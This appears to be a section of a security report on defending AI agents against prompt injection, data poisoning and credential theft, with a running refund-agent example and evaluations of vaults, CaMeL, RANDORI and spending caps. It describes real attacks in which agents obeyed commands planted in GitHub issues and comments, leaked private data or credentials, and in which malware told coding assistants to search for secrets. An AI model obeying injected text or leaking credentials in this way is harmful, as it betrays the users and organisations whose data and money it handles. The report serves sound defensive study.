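*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a vault of this kind, run on September 27, 2026. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they ran the tests in the company's account. Their code ran in the same sandbox as agents' code and had access to one connection at a time, first to FRED, an economic data service, and then to GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each check in advance.

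| What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Calling GitHub without supplying a credential | Succeeded, so the vault had added one |
| Reading the sandbox's 20 environment variables | No credential found |
| Checking 12 usual locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Calling three services that send back whatever they receive | No credential had reached them |
| Calling OpenAI, which the connection did not cover | Refused for lack of a credential |
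| Requesting a cloud identity from Amazon's and Google's internal services | No answer within six seconds |
| Calling FRED | Failed, because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request |

All 16 security checks had the expected result. The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no working connection could have passed most of the other checks. The researchers scored the FRED failure separately because it revealed nothing, but it does show that a vault can hold a key safely and still fail to use it correctly.

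This is good evidence that code in the sandbox could not find the credential in the obvious places. It is weaker evidence that a determined attacker would fail, because the researchers did not run prompt injections or test whether a redirect could carry the credential to another site. Their search also relied partly on known credential formats, so it could have missed a credential in an unfamiliar format.

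They did not verify the vault's encryption, its separation of customers' secrets, or its controls on administrators. A vault moves secrets away from the model but gathers many customers' secrets in one place, so customers depend on these protections if an intruder breaks into the vault company, as intruders did at several hosting platforms the following month.

### A hijacked agent can still ask

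Keeping a credential in a vault, where the agent never sees it, does not stop the agent from misusing it. Suppose the planted review causes the shop's agent to issue an $80 refund. The model outputs a refund request, and the trusted software attaches a token that expires in ten minutes, works only at the payment service and is tied to a key in secure hardware. The payment service checks all of this and pays. Monitoring for stolen tokens does not flag the request, because it comes from the usual server at a usual time. A false refund policy in the knowledge base would have the same effect.

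Kenney and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They rated eight threats before and after adding a vault, on a scale where 25 is the worst. The score for secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for indirect prompt injection fell only to 12, and the score for connections with excessive permissions fell from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, not measurements. The reasoning behind the last one is sound, though, because a token that permits deletion still permits it when the token is stored in a vault.

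The protections still affect how long the attacker keeps his access. If an injection makes the agent reveal an ordinary bearer token, the attacker can use the token from his own computer until it expires or someone revokes it. If the agent never has the token, the attacker has to work through the agent, and he loses access when it stops following his text. He is also subject to any limits the agent's software enforces, such as the shop's $200 cap.

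Asking a person to approve each action can stop a hijacked agent, but only if the person reads the requests. Both the OpenID group and NIST warn of consent fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests start to click "allow" without thinking. The OpenID group prefers that a person set rules in advance and approve only exceptional actions. It wants the authorisation system to enforce those rules so that the agent can't bypass them.

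### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed the Agent Authenticator, a design that combines many of these protections. It is modeled partly on passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key for each website. The user's device keeps the key, and the browser determines which site the key is for, so a fake site can't trick the user into handing over a usable login. An agent can't operate a passkey by itself, because a person has to touch a sensor or otherwise confirm each use.

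In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. For the shop, it might allow refunds of up to $200 until the end of the month and require the manager's approval for anything larger.

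When the agent tries to issue a refund, the software that runs it identifies the connected service to the authenticator. The model can't change this information, so an injected command can't obtain a signature for an attacker's website by misnaming the site. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the refund is over $200, it sends a summary to the manager's phone, and the manager's approval covers only that refund. The authenticator then signs the request, and the payment service also checks the signature and the mandate before it issues a short-lived, key-bound token.

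The authenticator also keeps a signed record of every request it allows or refuses. Each entry depends on the one before, so an intruder can't delete one from the middle without detection. The record identifies both the agent and the person whose mandate it used, which would fill the gap in the logs that the OpenID group describes.

Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, so no one has measured its speed, security or ease of use. He compared the design with five real incidents and concluded that it would have blocked three and contained two, but this is his own reading of the incident reports. In one of the three, a worm stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to spread through their software packages. The design would have required a person to approve each new release. Ganesan leaves it to future studies to determine whether the developers would have looked closely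 before approving.

The design also has technical gaps. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the hardware for a signature, so the authenticator has to rely on software checks, which an attacker with administrator rights could defeat. Services would also have to accept the new signatures and mandates. For those that don't, the authenticator can fetch an ordinary token and keep it from the model, which gives much the same protection as a vault. A hijacked agent can still do anything the mandate allows without approval, including issuing $80 refunds.

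### Official work on agent identity

The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds and publishes example security systems, is considering a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined the idea on February 5. NIST (2026) asked for public comments by April 2 on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to prevent or limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on the results.

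The project was still at an early stage in November, when its NIST page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page now mostly uses for AI.) The centre had released a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, but it was still collecting views on the project's scope and on whether to build a demonstration. It had not yet released a draft project description.

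The OpenID group told NIST that the most valuable thing it could publish was clear guidance against sharing credentials with agents, which companies could cite when refusing products that depend on such sharing. NIST's staff post calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", but a blog post carries less weight with a supplier than a formal standard. The token guidance by Galluzzo and Regenscheid is also still an initial public draft, although its comment period closed on January 30.

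Standards bodies outside government have produced more specific drafts. In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) approved working drafts on which MCP tools an agent may call and on what should happen when an action needs someone's approval. The foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) proposes a test of whether MCP products from different makers work together under company-managed authorisation. Compatibility matters because a company that can't connect its agent securely will probably fall back on an API key.

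Some questions about agents' identity and permissions have no agreed answer yet. Existing systems can't easily record that a person authorised one agent, which then passed part of the job to another, so the final service may receive only the last agent's identity. It is also unclear whether an agent keeps its identity after an update, or whether two agents with the same model but different instructions count as the same agent. The OpenID group gives the example of an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. Limiting the agent to the permissions all twelve share may leave it unable to do its job, but if it can use any member's permissions, the most junior member can use it to read the most senior member's files.

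## Attacks that combine the routes, and defences that cover more than one

An attacker who succeeds by one route often gains what he needs for another. A command hidden in a comment can make an agent reveal a token, and a stolen token can let the attacker publish software that steals more tokens. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how this happens. Security researchers demonstrated the first two, and attackers carried out the other two.

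### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On most public ones, anyone can post an "issue", such as a bug report. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a game and several private repositories. It used GitHub's official MCP server to connect the account to an assistant running Claude 4 Opus.

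Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the researchers posted an issue containing a command, then asked the assistant to look at the open issues. The assistant followed the command, fetching information from the account owner's private projects and publishing it in a proposed change to a public game project, where anyone could read it. The information included the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

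The assistant used its own token, not a stolen one, and sent GitHub only requests that the token permitted. Ganesan traces the leak to the token's scope, which covered every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the public game's repository would have prevented the leak, even if the command had fully taken over the assistant.

Invariant Labs also proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, which its own product can enforce. The user could then keep one token for many projects. But the rule would block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories, and it would not limit a thief who had copied the token.

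By default, Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets. Such a scan can catch a leaked API key but not a leaked salary, which has no recognisable format.

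### Secrets within reach of a stranger's comment

In the Comment and Control attack, an injected command led to the theft of credentials. Many projects run agents in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated tasks when something happens in a repository. An agent might review each proposed change on a machine that also holds the project's keys.

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that text in GitHub titles and comments could make three AI agents reveal credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The agents returned the credentials through GitHub, for example as a "finding" in a security review. The first two agents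 started automatically, but Copilot started only after someone assigned the issue to it.

All three companies confirmed the problem. Anthropic rated it critical and blocked one of its agent's tools, Google added warnings to its agent's prompt, and GitHub called it a known architectural limitation. Guan did not try to get past Anthropic's fix, but he argued that the cause remained because the agents still had powerful tools and secrets in the same environment as strangers' text. A warning in a prompt is also a weak fix. Running the review agent without the project's secrets would have stopped the command from leading to the theft, even if the model obeyed it.

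Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, measured how common the underlying weakness is. Their software checked whether text from strangers could reach an agent's prompt or influence an agent's answer that a later script would use. They confirmed 496 exploitable flaws in 13,392 automated workflows, and 343 of the flaws were previously unknown. They reported 187 of the new ones, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 by the time of writing.

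The 496 flaws vary greatly in severity, and not all of them would leak a project's keys. For example, one affects an agent that labels new issues in OpenAI's own Codex repository, where a successful attacker might achieve nothing worse than a wrong label.

Wang and colleagues also examined 1,033 reusable components for such workflows and found that only 21, about 2%, let a developer control who can trigger them. About 300 of the components turned out not to use a language model, so the share among those that do may be closer to 3%. Restricting the trigger to trusted contributors would keep most strangers' text from reaching the model.

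Prompt injection can also lead to credential theft outside GitHub. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in two agent frameworks. In both, an injected command could make the assistant's code-running tool obtain a cloud service token. Unit 42 blamed insecure design rather than the frameworks. Limiting which network addresses the tool can reach would block this particular theft.

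### Stolen tokens that publish software

Nx is a software build tool downloaded millions of times a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. In August 2025, attackers stole the project's npm publishing token through a flaw in a GitHub Actions workflow, according to NHIMG's *s1ngularity shows how npm supply chain attacks reach AI tools*. They used the token to release malicious versions of Nx, which searched each developer's computer for tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then uploaded what they found to a public GitHub repository.

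GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Inside the Credential Leak* (2025) counts 2,349 different credentials in 1,079 of these repositories. GitGuardian counts each repository as one infected machine, which assumes that each machine uploaded only once. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian checked.

The malware also told the victims' AI coding tools to search for secrets, as though the command came from the user. It targeted these tools on 366 machines, but only 95 produced the intended file. GitGuardian found that some tools had explicitly refused. Others may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as an expired login. The refusals gave limited protection because any program on the computer could read the credential files, and the malware also searched for them by conventional means.

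On August 28, a day after the first uploads, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets, 11,168 of them valid, in 2,399 of these repositories. GitHub had quickly deleted most of the original uploads, but many of the stolen tokens still worked.

Different controls would have broken each link in this chain:

- **From the workflow to the publishing token.** The registry can accept releases only from a project's registered build system, which proves its identity afresh each time. The project then has no lasting token to steal.
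- **From the malicious package to the developer's credentials.** Keys in secure hardware can't leave the machine, and a sandbox can stop a newly installed package from reading the developer's files.
- **From the stolen tokens to the private repositories.** GitHub could require fresh approval from the owner before a repository becomes public. Faster revocation would also have helped.

The first control fails if the attacker takes over the build system. Wang and colleagues cite such a case, Clinejection, in which a command injected into an issue eventually led to an unauthorised release of a software package. To prevent this, a project would need a person to approve each release.

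The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in 2025, steals a developer's npm and GitHub tokens, then uses them to publish infected versions of the packages that developer maintains. When other maintainers install those packages, the worm steals their tokens and infects their packages too. Ganesan identifies the cause as long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. Stolen tokens would have been useless elsewhere if they had been tied to one machine or build system. The worm doesn't need a language model, but coding agents are exposed to it because they install packages and often have the developer's tokens.

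None of these four chains depends on false information. An attacker could add data poisoning to such a chain, for instance by using a stolen login to change the shop's returns policy, but the best-documented combinations so far link injection, malicious software and stolen credentials.

### The routes compared

| | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Credential theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Somewhere to write text that the agent will read | A way to add or change information the agent relies on | A copy of the credential, for example from a log, laptop or supplier |
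| The model's part | Follows the attacker's command | Uses false information in its normal work | None, once the attacker has the credential |
| Evidence that remains | The command, if the log includes the full context, and the agent's tool calls | The false text, its edit history and any record of what the agent retrieved | The service's access logs, but often nothing in the agent's own |
| How long the effect lasts | While the text can still enter the context | Until someone corrects the source and every copy | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it |
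| Clean-up | Remove the text and any saved copies, then review the agent's actions | Restore the correct version, trace notes made from the false one, then review past decisions | Revoke and replace the credential, then check what the attacker did and which other secrets he reached |

After a combined attack, the defender has more than one thing to clean up. A project hit by Comment and Control should revoke the exposed keys before it deletes the comment, because the attacker can use the keys immediately, while deleting the comment protects only the next run of the agent.

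### A spending cap in three places

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. It covers all three routes, but only if the service the agent connects to enforces it.

The kitchen shop normally refunds about $400 a day. Suppose it wants to limit refunds to $200 each and $1,000 a day in total. It can write these limits in the agent's prompt, build them into the agent's software, or set them at the payment service.

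**An injected command.** A planted review contains a command to issue refunds to the attacker, who has bought several items. If the refund limits are only in the prompt, the model may follow either the limits or the review. Checking the limits in the agent's software or at the payment service still works, because the review can't change the code that enforces them.

**A false refund policy.** The help page now gives customers 600 days to return damaged goods. The agent refunds old blenders at $80 each, so the $200 per-refund limit never applies, but the $1,000 daily limit stops the payments. A daily limit in the prompt would be less dependable, because the model would have to keep a correct running total and the false page might state a higher limit.

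A thief who has stolen the agent's payment token can send refund requests from his own computer. He never contacts the agent, so the limits in its prompt and software don't apply to him. A limit at the payment service would hold him to $1,000 a day. Without it, 500 refunds of $199 would cost the shop $99,500.

| Where the limit is | Injected command | False refund policy | Stolen payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
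| The agent's prompt | Unreliable | Helps if the model applies it correctly | No effect |
| The agent's software | Works | Works | No effect |
| The payment service | Works | Works | Works |

For all three attacks, a limit at the payment service gives the shop a simple bound:

total loss ≤ daily limit × number of days before someone stops the attack

If a thief had the token for 12 days, the minimum for the Drift attacker, the shop would lose at most $12,000. A false policy that went unnoticed for 60 days could cost up to $60,000, so the shop still needs to detect the attack. The limit also helps with detection, because a shop that usually refunds $400 a day should investigate when it reaches $1,000.

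A spending cap makes honest customers wait once an attacker has used up the day's allowance. An attacker could also raise the cap if the stolen credential has permission to change it, as the manager's own login probably does, so raising it should require separate approval. The cap limits only the total amount refunded, so an undeserved $80 refund can still go through if it fits within the limit.

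Many companies have not taken even the basic step of reducing their agents' permissions. M3AAWG, an industry group of email, internet and hosting companies, told NIST that its members see deployments that give agents "far too much access with insufficient containment".

### What an approver needs to know

Human approval can also cover several routes, provided the approver has accurate information and the attacker can't bypass the approval request. The manager would probably reject a $900 refund to a stranger if the payment service sent the details to his phone, but he might approve it if the agent described it as a refund he had already authorised. In Choi and colleagues' tests of agent data injection, coding agents passed on the forged attribution that had misled them.

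Poisoned data can mislead the approver directly. A manager asked to approve a $300 refund for a mixer bought 500 days ago may check the help page, find the false 600-day policy and approve the refund. A second source, such as a signed copy of the policy, would help more than a second person reading the same page.

Approval in the agent's own software also doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen token outside that software. If the payment service requires approval, the thief needs it too. To limit consent fatigue, many organisations want to reserve approval for important actions. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that several companies recommended this to NIST. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint.

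### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" offers a way to decide when an agent needs a person's supervision or a different design. Vaughan (2026), who credits the Cloud Security Alliance with formalising the rule, applies it to Comment and Control. In that version, an automated agent should never do all three of these things at once:

- process untrusted input
- hold sensitive credentials
- use tools that change something, such as files or data on another system.

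The agents in Comment and Control did all three, and so did the assistant in the GitHub MCP case. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes that case with a similar test, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. This test concerns leaks, whereas the Rule of Two also covers an agent that makes a payment it shouldn't without revealing anything.

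The shop's refund agent breaks the rule too, since it reads customers' messages, can use the payment token and issues refunds. The shop could divide the job between an agent, which would read the message and fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list, and ordinary software, which would then check the order and request the refund. This works only if the form has no free-text fields, because the attacker's command could pass through a "comments" field to a second agent that reads it.

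An agent can follow the rule and still cause harm. For example, an agent with no credentials that reads strangers' text and can change files may delete the wrong files. The rule also depends on correctly judging which input is untrusted. The shop would naturally trust its own help pages, including the one with the false refund window. The rule restricts agents, so it has no effect on someone who already has the token.

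### How CaMeL separates plans from data

The Rule of Two applies to an agent as a whole. Designs that track data flow separate trusted from untrusted material inside the agent, so the agent can do all three things with less risk. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's idea of using one model to plan and another to read untrusted material.

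Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's PDF. In the design explained in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model receives the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the PDF. It writes a short program to open the file, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second, quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the PDF and returns the two values. If the PDF contains a command to email the customer list to someone, the command has no effect on the program, because the privileged model wrote it without reading the file.

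A false account number could still pass through the program as data. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a special interpreter that tracks where each value came from. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe this kind of tracking with labels, where U means untrusted and S means secret. If the program computes z from x and y, then z receives the labels of both:

label(z) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

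A policy can then allow a payment only if

U ∉ label(account number)

This would block an account number that an attacker had put in the PDF. It would also block the genuine one, because both come from the same untrusted file, and that can prevent the agent from doing its job.

Garby and colleagues found that, on AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL with its policies switched on blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half as many as with the policies off. Choi and colleagues' tests showed a similar drop in completed tasks for the strict version.

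With the policies off, CaMeL still resisted most attacks. Garby and colleagues point out that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool or file that a legitimate plan for the task wouldn't include. Separating planning from reading is usually enough to stop those. In the other 47, the plan already includes what the attacker needs, but CaMeL without policies resisted 138 of 141 such attacks in runs with one model.

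The separation itself can make agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for teams of agents. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, and stronger models do this better. Better models may reduce the loss further, but a strict policy will still reject an account number from an untrusted file.

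CaMeL also assumes that the person giving the instructions is trustworthy. This is reasonable for the manager and his invoice, but the refund agent takes requests from customers, any of whom may be an attacker. The shop would have to base the plan on the developer's instructions and treat the customer's whole message as untrusted data.

### CaMeL against adaptive attacks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences using a program that rewrites an injection up to six times, with each version's success rate as its only feedback. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks on four of the five models. The drop was at most seven percentage points for Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, and for ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value to the user. Several of the *AutoDojo* researchers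 also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

The input classifiers did much worse. On the older model GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user asked the agent to do whatever an outside document said, such as everything on an online to-do list. In the second case, an attacker's text can look like an ordinary list item, so a classifier has little to detect.

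Open-ended requests can defeat CaMeL as well. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained, so the attacker could choose the action despite the separation. Users can reduce the risk by naming the action they want.

### When one agent instructs another

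CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. A command in the database reached the coordinator as untrusted data, as it should have. But the coordinator included the data in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated those instructions as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

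The revised design, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything from a tool's output from entering the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

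The 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this may be because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would help the newest models against an adaptive attacker.

### Proofs, and a false invoice

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. For example, a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, and CaMeL misses this because it labels only the steps that run. They designed a small programming language in which they could prove that such leaks don't occur. In any program in the language that never reclassifies data, a secret can't affect the probability of any result that an unauthorised observer can see, except whether the program finishes. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

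The RANDORI agent also allows a plan to "endorse" an untrusted value, marking it as acceptable for a sensitive action. The plan for the manager's invoice could endorse the account number in that one PDF. The model must choose what to endorse before it receives any outside data. RANDORI completed about twice as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

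Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this kind of attack outside the scope of data-flow tracking. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind.

Like other provenance records, the labels used in data-flow tracking don't establish that a value is true, so the poisoned 600-day refund window on the shop's own help page would still be labelled trusted. Data-flow tracking also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token, because the thief's requests don't pass through the interpreter.

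### Which defences should come first

Security specialists disagree about how to divide attention between the model's special weaknesses and ordinary access control. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-5) reports wide agreement among commenters on NIST's January 2026 request that agents bring new kinds of threat and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

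Few commenters wanted to choose one approach and discard the other. Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed more than 80 comments in their digest and found that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing security frameworks rather than write a separate one for agents. Commenters generally ranked indirect prompt injection as the greatest threat. Several argued for at least one fixed control outside the model, and the most frequent recommendation was to combine least privilege, isolation and monitoring.

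The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness". This admission deserves some weight because the forum represents leading AI developers, who have a commercial interest in describing their models as safe. The popularity of particular remedies deserves less weight because many commenters sell identity or monitoring products, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a company whose design becomes the standard could gain a lasting advantage.

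"Access control" also has more than one meaning in this debate. It can mean limiting what an agent, such as a refund agent, may do, or limiting who may use a model's abilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* argues that restrictions on a model's behaviour are insufficient, but one of its main proposals is to limit who may use the most powerful hacking abilities.

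There is a strong case for starting with ordinary access control when an agent handles money. Training the model makes each attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying, as in the 200-attempt tests of Claude Opus 4.6. If an attack did succeed, a limit at the service would still hold the shop's loss to at most $1,000 a day. The same limit works against a false policy and a stolen token, which training against injection does little or nothing to stop.

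The model and its data still need defences against harm that falls within the limit. These defences matter most for an agent that only answers questions, because it has no payments to cap. A token with narrower permissions would not stop such an agent from wrongly telling a customer with a damaged blender that the refund window has closed.
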